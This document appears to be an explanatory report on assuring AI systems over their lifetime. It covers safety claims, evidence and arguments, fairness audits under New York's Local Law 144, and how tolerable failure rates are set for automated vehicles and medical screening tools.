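# Assurance of AI systems: how developers and buyers can establish that an algorithm will behave as expected over its lifetime

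## What assurance is and what its evidence consists of

Assurance of an AI system means gathering evidence about how the system behaves, and arguing from that evidence, so that people can judge how far to rely on it. The term comes from accountancy. Engineers already assure flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices, and they now want to do the same for systems that contain trained models. Assurance is needed because the people who approve a system have rarely built it and cannot tell from looking at it how it will behave. According to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide for non-specialists from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), weak assurance leads organisations to put systems into use while they are still unsafe, or to wait too long and lose the benefit.

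*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the current international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Most of the difficulty is in justifying the confidence. A fleet manager who has watched a driverless van for a month without incident may feel confident in it, and the van may deserve that confidence, but neither fact gives anyone else a reason to rely on it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, distinguishes a system that deserves trust from one that people happen to trust. He calls a system assured only when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence to permit its use in a stated context. He compares machine learning with early civil engineering, when builders often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much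 weight it would carry.

An assurance argument gives grounds for thinking that a system is unlikely to fail under stated conditions. Some doubt always remains, so assurance is weaker than a guarantee, which rules failure out. It also differs from insurance, which pays somebody after a loss. A haulier that insures an untested van protects its own finances but does not make the van any safer for pedestrians.

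### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Assurance requires a claim, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. The claim sets limits on the property's value, the uncertainty about that value, the period and the conditions. "The van is safe" is too vague to assure, because nothing would settle whether it is true. A claim for a delivery van might be that, with 95% confidence, release 4.2 will drive through fewer than one in every 100,000 stop signs without stopping, over twelve months, on roads in one named town with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and without snow. Engineers call the stated conditions the operating domain. A claim about *embodied* AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, also needs the items listed in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026): the versions of the model and the system, the tasks,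 who or what has authority to act, and the criteria for acceptable risk.

Evidence is the data that bear on the claim, such as results from tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the developer photographed 50,000 stop signs on a test track and the model found every one. To support the claim about the town, someone still has to explain why a model that finds clean signs on a track would also find signs that are faded, leaning or half hidden by a hedge.

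The argument connecting evidence to claims is the part of assurance that most often goes missing without anyone noticing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when each element is absent. Without evidence, there is no basis for confidence in the claims. Without claims, testing is unfocused and satisfies a procedure without informing anyone. Claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance, and the paper identifies this as the weak link for the AI agents it covers. A logically valid argument can still fail because one of its premises is false, which is a good reason to write the assumptions down. They usually go in the assurance case, a structured document that sets out the claims, argument and evidence together (called a safety case when the claim is about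 safety).

### The model and the system around it

The trained model is one component of a system that also includes sensors, other software, hardware, people and procedures. In the van's case, these include the camera, the brakes, the remote operator and the mechanic who cleans the lens. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) illustrates the difference with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that uses it.

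Evidence about an AI component alone can mislead, because harm comes from the whole system, including the people who use it. Tate gives the example of AI tools for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. When the tools were used in clinical practice, costs rose, detection did not improve, and some patients fared worse. Researchers have attributed the difference to how people behave when they know they are in an experiment. Tate therefore counts a system as trustworthy only if it does its job and avoids undesirable behaviour, and the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly.

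A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a stop sign that the van has not detected, which can lead to a collision. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the classical procedure, in which engineers list the hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and then look for hazards again because the changes can introduce new ones. For example, a fire suppression system reduces the danger of fire but can itself fail. After several rounds, the engineers have a set of safety requirements, which are checkable limits on what the system does.

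Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the real need. Dstl puts these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" If the van's specification calls for detecting stop signs at 40 metres, testers can verify that with a tape measure and a camera. Validation means checking whether 40 metres is enough. At 50 km/h, a van that can slow by only 1.5 metres per second each second, as on ice, needs about 64 metres to stop, so a van that meets its specification would still fail to stop before the junction. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be exact, whereas validation rests on assumptions about the environment, which are often the hardest part of the whole process and the most prone to error.

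### Evidence from the process and from the product

Some evidence concerns how the developer built the system. The developer might show that several people labelled the same images independently and that the team resolved their disagreements, and might also produce a change log showing that nobody altered the training data without approval. Dstl call this process-based assurance.

Product-based assurance relies on evidence of what the finished system does. This evidence includes an independent team's results from testing on images the developer never had, and the record of failures from vans already in service.

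An owner needs evidence about both the product and the process. Careful people following a good process can still build a van that misses signs. Product tests cover only the cases the testers tried, at the time they tried them, and evidence about the process gives some reason to expect similar behaviour in other cases. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution explains in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that testing covers products, while certification covers the organisation. A supplier's certificate under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, is therefore evidence about its process and does not show how the van behaves.

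People who build a system, or want to buy it, tend to collect evidence in its favour. They have to look just as deliberately for evidence against it, by trying to make it fail. If the system has already succeeded a hundred times on clear afternoons, another nine hundred successes in the same conditions add little evidence. Testing it in low sun may produce a failure that refutes the claim or forces the developer to narrow it. Dstl's rule of thumb is that a team that has found no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. The assurance case should include failures as well as successes, and explain what the developer did about each failure.

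### What changes when a model learns from examples

In conventional software, engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones. For example, if a van must stop at every stop sign, a high-level software requirement might be that the program report each sign while it is still at least 40 metres away. Low-level requirements then specify how the program does this, and each piece of code and each test refers back to one of them. An assessor can therefore trace the original requirement to the code that implements it, or start from a piece of code and find out why it is there.

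Training breaks the chain near the bottom, because nobody writes the low-level requirements. The developer supplies labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs match the labels closely enough. The images partly replace the missing requirements, but they are imprecise. A folder of photographs labelled "stop sign" amounts to an instruction to treat similar things as stop signs, without defining "similar". If the folder has no snow-covered signs, the specification has a gap, and reviewers have no written requirement in which to spot it.

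Part of the specification is also implicit in the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. Dstl give the example of a model that mistakes a stop sign for a 50 mph speed limit. A loss function that penalises all errors equally scores this as no worse than confusing two harmless signs, whatever the safety engineers intended. When a model fails a test, the developer may not know what to change, because no faulty line of code explains the failure.

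The UK Ministry of Defence's directive for its own AI projects, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), acknowledges that traceability often disappears at the low-level stage, in both directions. It therefore requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. This is reasonable, but it replaces many small checks with one large judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful, because classical assurance depends on near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. They would rather place simpler, better understood mechanisms around the model than rely on the model itself.

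### Why a good accuracy score is not a safety claim

A detector that finds 99% of the signs in a test set of 10,000 images, each showing one sign, misses 100 signs. If all 100 are among the set's 200 images of rainy nights, the detector misses half the signs on rainy nights, even though its overall score is 99%. Engineers therefore report separate results for such parts of the operating domain, which they call slices. A single score also counts every error equally, although declaring a sick patient healthy has quite different consequences from declaring a healthy one sick.

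Systems with the same score can also fail on different cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy against human coding ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. Agreement between setups did not prove a label correct, since on 191 questions all eight gave the same label and it differed from the human one. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all the setups agreed, the baseline setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its labels had changed.

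The last result should worry any buyer, even though parliamentary topics differ greatly from road safety and human coders also make mistakes. A supplier can raise a test score in the same way by dropping "ambiguous" images from the test set. A safety claim concerns how often the whole system reaches a hazard in its operating domain. Accuracy on a fixed set of images is one piece of evidence for such a claim, and its value depends on the argument connecting that accuracy to the claim.

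### How much evidence a system needs

Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences. Exposure is how much the system is used, which depends on the number of units and the years in service. Suppose a driving function fails once in every million hours of operation. The three deployments below are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies generally.

| Deployment | Units | Hours per unit per year | Years | Total hours | Expected failures |
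|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local trial | 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| Delivery fleet | 500 | 2,000 | 5 | 5 million | 5 |
| Mass-market car | 100,000 | 400 | 10 | 400 million | 400 |

Over ten years, 400 failures would be a nuisance if each were a needless stop at the kerb, but a disaster if each time the car drove through a stop sign into crossing traffic. In the second case, the manufacturer needs a far lower failure rate and much more evidence that it has achieved one. The evidence that was ample for the trial is almost useless for assessing the car.

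Civil aviation shows how demanding assurance can be. It requires that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire operating life of all airplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The upper end is about 1.5 billion hours, hence the familiar target of roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. There was no comparable consensus for AI systems when Dstl wrote its guide. Dstl said that how much assurance is proportionate to a given risk was an unanswered question, and advised developers to argue it case by case.

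### Who decides what

The developer decides what to claim about the system and when it is ready to offer. The commissioning owner, the person or organisation that orders or buys the system and answers for the risk, decides whether to use it, where, and how much remaining risk to accept. The user decides from moment to moment whether to rely on the system or step in, and needs training and a clear interface more than a long report. An independent assessor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The regulator decides whether the law permits the use and on what conditions.

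These parties want different things from the same evidence. Tate notes that a vendor cares about profit and liability, a buyer about safety and value for money, and a regulator about conformity with laws and standards. The assessor's judgement is also narrower than the owner's. Richard and colleagues describe testing as generating data and evaluation as judging that data against criteria. They separate both from the decision to put a system into use, which also weighs need, cost and schedule. If the owner treats the assessor's report as that decision, nobody has taken responsibility for the risk.

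This is easier to get wrong when buying a finished product, because the developer may have approved its own work for a setting very different from the buyer's. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said at the conference ICAEW reported on that nobody can evaluate a system without absolute clarity about its exact use. He considered the generic evaluations that OpenAI publishes with its models useful first steps.

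### The lifetime of a system, in order

Each decision along the way needs its own argument, since the case for letting a prototype onto a test range differs from the case for selling it. The developer and owner first define what the van is for, where it will drive and which failures they can tolerate. They then decide what data can represent those conditions, and the developer collects, labels and protects that data. Testing follows, starting with the model on images the developer kept out of training and moving on to the assembled van. If the results leave too much doubt, engineers add safeguards such as a guard, which is a separate mechanism that checks the model's input or output and can stop the van. At release, the owner accepts the remaining risk for a stated version, place and period.

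The evidence starts to go out of date immediately. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a single snapshot before deployment is a poor basis for certifying such systems, and that each safety claim should come with the assumptions its evidence depends on. Towns put up new signs, hedges grow and lenses scratch, so the images from the road drift away from those in the test set. Monitoring is meant to detect this while the van is in service. When the developer retrains the model or the owner moves the van to another town, the team works out which claims the change affects and gathers new evidence for them. UK defence guidance now follows this pattern. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes a practitioner's handbook from the Defence AI Centre that is structured around the system's lifecycle.

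For retirement, the last stage of a system's life, *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends revoking access and deleting records that could disclose private data, while keeping the minimum evidence needed for later verification. For the van's owner, that includes a record of which version was driving on which day, because an injury claim can arrive after the van has been scrapped.

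## How assurance differs from a fairness review

A fairness review examines whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people without a good reason. An assurance team compares the system's behaviour with a fixed limit, across the whole operating domain and for as long as the system is in use. A good result in a fairness review therefore does not prove that the system is safe, though owners can easily mistake it for proof.

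| | Fairness review | Assurance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do outcomes or errors differ between groups without good reason? | Will the system stay within a stated limit? |
| Quantity | Selection rates or error rates, by group | Rate of hazardous failures of the whole system |
| Compared with | Another group | A fixed limit |
| Period | Usually a stretch of past use | From release to retirement, including updates |
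| Person served | Anyone whom the system treats worse because of their group | Anyone the system could harm, and the owner who answers for it |

Assurance is a method of establishing that a system has certain properties, and fairness is one such property. A developer could assure a claim about fairness, for example that a hiring tool will select women at no less than 90% of the rate for men at one named employer over the next twelve months. Fairness reviews usually report what happened in one set of past data without establishing whether it will continue.

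### The usual fairness measures

The simplest measures use the selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for interviews, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. That is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US federal rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists the rule among the established tools of bias auditing.

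Other auditors subtract the rates. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) takes the largest difference between any two groups and records which group has the higher rate. In the interview example, the difference is 10 percentage points. The choice of measure matters most when selection is rare. With rates of 1% and 2%, the difference is only 1 percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5.

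Neither measure depends on whether the tool selected the right people. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would score close to a perfect 1.0. When the correct answer is known, auditors can compare errors instead:

miss rate = ill patients whom the tool clears ÷ all ill patients

difference in miss rates = miss rate in group A − miss rate in group B

Checking an algorithm's predictions against actual outcomes takes more work. In medicine, somebody has to find out who was really ill, perhaps through months of follow-up. In hiring, it is often impossible, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

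An older method comes from research on discrimination. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a blog post from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, gives the example of sending out two equally good résumés, one with a white British-sounding name and one with a South Asian-sounding name. This isolates the effect of the name but does not show whether a hiring tool is good at finding capable people.

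All of these figures depend on who is in the data. Ajarra and Basu note that disparities among very rare cases contribute little to their measure. That is reasonable in a summary of how a system treats large groups but would be dangerous in a safety claim, because a rare failure may kill someone.

### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a fairness review of certain hiring tools. An employer may not use such a tool to screen candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, tell candidates who live in the city about it.

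The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The city's rules include a worked example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.979, close to parity. But the tool selects only seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and the ratio of their selection rate to white men's is 0.789, just below four-fifths. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so a single selection decides whether it falls below four-fifths. These women are less than 1% of the applicants, and an auditor may leave any group below 2% out of the ratios, provided the summary explains why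 and gives the group's size and selection rate.

### What the law leaves out

The required calculation does not show whether the tool finds people who can do the job. It covers neither age nor disability. The rules set no passing ratio. The city's guidance says the law requires no specific action if the results look bad, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The audit's rules on data fall well short of assurance. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if they were hiring for a different kind of job. An assurance team would treat that as evidence from outside the operating domain and would want an argument for why it applies to the new employer's hiring. The audit also expires on a fixed date, whether or not the model has changed. If the vendor retrained the model a month after the audit, the published ratios would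 describe a model no longer in use.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The choice can change the result, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found in an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93 if everyone else was a man. The researchers found no statistically significant disparity in these overall figures. When they examined the process stage by stage, they found five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

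The researchers conclude that the system would have passed an audit of the kind New York requires. This is slightly unfair to New York's rules, which count selection at the point where the tool acts, so an audit of a shortlisting tool would at least cover shortlists. But an auditor who pooled jobs at every salary could still miss the disparity.

### How New York has enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources, and that it had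 not received many complaints.

The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, which failed to route 75% of them to the department. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report, reports two complaints over the period. Because the helpline misrouted so many calls, this low number is poor evidence that employers were complying. The department also found only one problem when it reviewed 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits.

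*Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. The 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since employers with poor ratios have the most reason not to publish. The rules also leave employers room to decide that the law does not apply, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

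Enforcement may now become stricter. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

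### Two screening tools

In an invented example, a hospital wants a tool that reads scans and decides which patients should see a specialist. The hospital will accept a miss rate of at most 2%. It tests two products on the scans of 10,000 patients known to be ill, 9,000 from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one.

| Tool | Group | Ill patients | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Larger | 9,000 | 1,080 | 12% |
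| A | Smaller | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| B | Larger | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| B | Smaller | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Tool A has the same miss rate for each group, so a reviewer who looked only at equality would pass it. But it misses 1,200 ill patients, and the hospital's limit is 200.

Tool B misses 150 patients in all, or 1.5%, which is within the limit. But 40% of the missed patients are in the smaller group, which has only a tenth of the ill patients. If the hospital asks only for the overall figure, it will buy a tool that misses patients in that group at three times the acceptable rate.

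If the hospital required equal miss rates, the developer could comply by making Tool B worse for the larger group. With a 6% miss rate in both groups, the gap would disappear, but the number of missed patients would rise from 150 to 600. It would be better to require a miss rate of no more than 2% in each group. The developer would then have to lower the 6% rate and would gain nothing by making the tool worse for the larger group. A gap might remain, for example between 1% and 2%, and a fairness reviewer could reasonably ask why.

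The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, because a tool that referred every patient to a specialist would miss nobody in either group but would be useless. The test must also include enough ill patients from the smaller group. If it included only 50, a tool with a true miss rate of 6% would miss one or none of them about 19% of the time, and the hospital would record a miss rate of 2% or lower.

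### When a group's error rate is a hazard

Tool B's missed diagnoses are a problem of both fairness and safety. An ill patient whom the tool clears may go home without treatment, and this hazard arises six times as often for patients in the smaller group. A safety engineer should put that on the hazard list whether or not any discrimination law applies. Such a disparity is plausible, since Ajarra and Basu cite four studies of harmful bias in medical imaging.

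Groups with similar detection rates can face very different risks. Suppose a van's detector finds 99.9% of adults who step into the road and 99.5% of children. The difference is only 0.4 percentage points, but the detector misses children five times as often as adults.

Engineers will look for such gaps only if the description of the operating domain includes people as well as roads and weather. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes a template for this description that lists protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. She wants assessors to consider them throughout the system's life. Testers then measure results separately for each group.

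Hiring is different because there is no safe selection rate. An employer with five vacancies and 500 applicants has to reject nearly everyone, so the rejections do not show that the tool is faulty. Most of the information comes from comparing selection rates between groups, and no absolute limit can replace that comparison.

### Whether fairness belongs inside assurance

Public bodies in Britain tend to define assurance broadly. The UK government names fairness as one of five principles that assurance helps organisations put into practice. Its list of assurance techniques includes bias audits and formal verification, which can use mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement. The Alan Turing Institute's *Presenting Trustworthy Assurance* borrows the assurance case from safety engineering and applies it to ethical goals such as privacy. In one example, an organisation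 buying a therapy chatbot for returning service members asks how the developers measured its clinical efficacy in different subgroups. Some auditors in New York have taken a similarly broad approach. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) add governance and risk assessment to the calculations that the city requires.

CDEI also counts bias audits as assurance, but it distinguishes checking a system against a set standard from open-ended assessment of the risks the system poses. It places bias audits in the second group and doubts that any single concept of fairness will be accepted in every context. New York's bias audit fits neither group well, because it has the fixed formula and independent auditor of a compliance check but no standard that a tool could fail.

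Safety engineers have reasons to assess the properties separately. Khlaaf warns that using the vocabulary of safety without its rigour can mislead people about what a system has been shown to do. If auditors say they have "assured" Tool A when they have checked only that it treats two groups alike, its owner may well put it into use. The broad definition does little harm if each property has its own claim, limit and evidence. It becomes dangerous when a supplier merges the properties into one verdict such as "trustworthy", because a good result on fairness can then hide a bad one on safety.

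### Doing what the builder intended

Khlaaf mainly argues that safety is separate from a system's requirements. Safety means preventing the system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way. Some AI developers instead treat a system as safe if it does what its builders want, or if its goals match human values, which they call value alignment. Khlaaf counts statements of what people want from a system as requirements, and a system can meet its specification perfectly and still cause harm.

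In her example, an automated vehicle approaching a turn has a system requirement to move into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit, a driver behind would slow from 50 km/h to about 43 km/h in one second. A vehicle that cuts in sharply can meet the system requirement and still endanger another road user.

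Builders can write a safety requirement into the specification, such as "move into the correct lane without forcing anyone to brake hard", and it then becomes part of the intent. Khlaaf anticipates this objection and answers that a complex system built to a well-meant specification will still produce harms that nobody has explored, so a risk assessment remains necessary. This is convincing as advice about how to work, since people who write down what they want are not necessarily looking for what could go wrong. It is weaker as a distinction between two kinds of requirement, because once somebody finds a hazard and writes it down, avoiding it becomes part of the specification.

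Khlaaf also criticises measures of alignment as subjective at best. Her own definition of safety is partly subjective too, because somebody has to decide which effects are "undesirable". The hospital's 2% limit was a judgement about acceptable harm, and another hospital might choose 1%. But once people have agreed on a safety limit, anyone can check whether the system meets it.

Fairness can still be a safety matter in her argument. In her example of a hazard, a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in 1,000 and one in ten. She separates intent from harm, and a fairness target can be part of the intent. If the hospital's specification had required only equal treatment, Tool A would have met it and still missed 1,200 ill patients.

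## Stating the purpose, the operating conditions and the tolerable failure rate

So far, this report has taken the hospital's limit of 2% and the van's limit of one stop sign in 100,000 as given. Somebody has to choose such limits and be able to defend them, because every later test measures the system against them. Once the owner has decided how the system will be used and how much harm is tolerable, the developer works out the requirements for the model.

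### Describing the use and the conditions

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that drives a car through motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper's simplified product definition lists the conditions in which the system works, including tunnels and night driving, and those in which it must not switch on or must ask the driver to take over, such as rain, roadworks and an approaching exit. The definition also specifies that the car makes a controlled stop in its lane if the driver does not respond. Without this requirement, it would leave open what the car does when rain starts and the driver does not take over.

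An omission at this stage can go unnoticed in all the later work. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, engineers look for departures from the intended function. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car hitting a pothole at full speed. Unless the product definition requires the car to adapt to bad road surfaces, this is not a malfunction, and the analysis does not cover it.

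The owner and developer also set the system boundary, which determines what else can catch the model's mistakes. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the University of York's method for assuring learned components, advises developers to set lower performance requirements for the model where another component provides a backup. For example, if a self-driving van carries a digital map of stop signs, its camera can miss more signs for the same overall risk. A remote operator may also catch mistakes, but people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, so the developer cannot assume the operator will catch them all.

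The operating domain should be defined by measurable conditions. A rainfall limit in millimetres per hour, unlike "no heavy rain", lets the van detect when it has reached the limit. Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, chose an extremely narrow domain for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. It covers rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The domain is too narrow for a commercial car, but it allowed the team to complete a safety case for the learned component.

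In medicine, the operating conditions that matter may be institutional. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to hospitals' admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

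Stated operating limits may soon matter for the approval of automated vehicles in Great Britain. The government's draft safety principles include operating within defined limits. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports these principles.

### Finding the hazards

Werling and colleagues list hazards by pairing each traffic situation with each way the vehicle could behave wrongly in it, ignoring the causes for the time being. "The van fails to stop while traffic is crossing" is one hazard, whether the cause is a dirty lens, a software bug or worn brakes. This keeps the list short enough to work through.

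The list needs to include both missed detections and false alarms. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK: missing a pedestrian and braking when nothing is there. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake. Needless emergency braking can also kill, and nobody in the car can counteract it.

No list of hazards is certain to be complete. Developers can start from a US government classification of crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, according to Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) in *The missing link*. They suggest that the other 0.6% could be used to estimate the risk from unlisted hazards. This approach assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same ways as vehicles driven by people, which is doubtful for a van that might mistake an advertisement for a stop sign.

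For each hazard, the team can accept the risk, change the product or write a safety requirement. In Werling and colleagues' experience, changing the product usually reduces risk most. If a hedge hides the stop sign at one junction, sending the van down another street may be better than trying to train a detector to detect the sign through leaves.

### Setting the tolerable rate

Rules for automated vehicles often use human driving as their baseline, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds in both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. A common version is positive risk balance, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines as a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. Werling and colleagues illustrate the calculation with 140 severe injuries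 and ten deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, a combined rate of 0.15 per million hours. They divide this rate by a safety factor so that the system has to do better than people by a margin.

A target of parity with human drivers is easy to explain and can be calculated from accident statistics, but it is hard to choose which drivers to use for comparison. A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than an average driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired. The human accident data must also come from the same operating conditions. Werling and colleagues warn that people may crash less in a narrower operating domain, which would make the target stricter. Of the two regulations, only the EU's ties the comparison to the operating domain.

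The comparison also depends on the quality of the records. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four US cities. The study also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Even an accurate average can hide a new danger, for example if a vehicle avoids many minor collisions but hits more pedestrians. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates criteria for the total risk from criteria for particular scenarios.

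A fixed numerical target, like the hospital's 2%, stays the same when someone revises the accident statistics. Engineers can divide it among components and use it for tasks that no person does. But someone still has to justify the number, which Khlaaf considers especially hard for AI because developers cannot quantify its new kinds of failure as they can those of conventional control systems. Ordinary testing also cannot show that a system meets a very low target, such as aviation's.

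The remaining approach is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the established ways to decide what risk is acceptable. It gives the developer a reason to keep improving the system after meeting a target. If a cheap lens heater would halve the signs missed on cold mornings, the developer should fit it even though the van already meets its target. The approach has two weaknesses. The party judging what is practicable is often the one that would pay for the improvement, and testers have no pass mark to test against.

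For the van, it is best to combine these approaches. The owner can use careful human driving in the same town to set an upper limit on the failure rate, stated as a fixed number that testers can check. The developer should then list the further improvements it rejected, with their costs, so that the owner can challenge those decisions.

### From harm to a limit on the detector

For situations that come and go, such as meeting a stop sign, Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

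injury rate = rate of the situation × probability that the system fails in it × probability of a collision after the failure × probability of injury in the collision

Engineers can turn this round to find the failure probability they can allow. Suppose the owner tolerates five serious injuries per 100 million hours from missed stop signs. The van meets five signs an hour, one failure to stop in 100 leads to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. The figures are invented, but the calculation is the one a real team would make:

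0.00000005 ÷ (5 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.00001

The van's limit is one failure per 100,000 signs. A delivery fleet that drives five million hours would pass 25 million signs. At the limit, it would drive through 250 of them, with two or three collisions and a one-in-four chance of a serious injury. An owner can judge those figures more easily than a probability of failure per sign. The limit depends heavily on the guess about how often a failure leads to a collision. If one failure in ten did, the limit would have to be ten times stricter. Multiplying averages can also mislead when one condition affects several of them, as fog may hide both the sign from the van and the van from crossing drivers.

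The limit applies to the whole van, so the developer has to divide it among the van's components. Salay and colleagues call the total a "risk budget". If the detector gets half, it can be allowed to cause the van to miss one sign in 200,000. If the map catches 99% of the signs that the camera misses, the camera can miss one in 2,000. That allowance assumes that the map and camera fail independently, but a temporary sign at roadworks may be both absent from the map and mounted at an odd angle. If the map catches only 90% of the camera's misses, the allowance shrinks to one in 20,000.

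### The stop-sign example in AMLAS

AMLAS takes the tolerable level of risk as an input. In its first stage, developers set safety requirements for the component that do not depend on how it works. In the second, they translate these into requirements on quantities they can measure on a trained model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate both stages with a stop-sign detector. They suggest basing the permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles on a careful and competent driver, then accounting for how many signs the vehicle meets over that distance. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, they express the requirements per frame.

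| Requirement | Limit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% of frames with a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres | The vehicle enters a junction without stopping |
| False detection | Less than 1% in each frame | A needless stop causes a rear-end collision |
| Location | Within 1.2 metres of the true position | The vehicle responds to a sign meant for other traffic |

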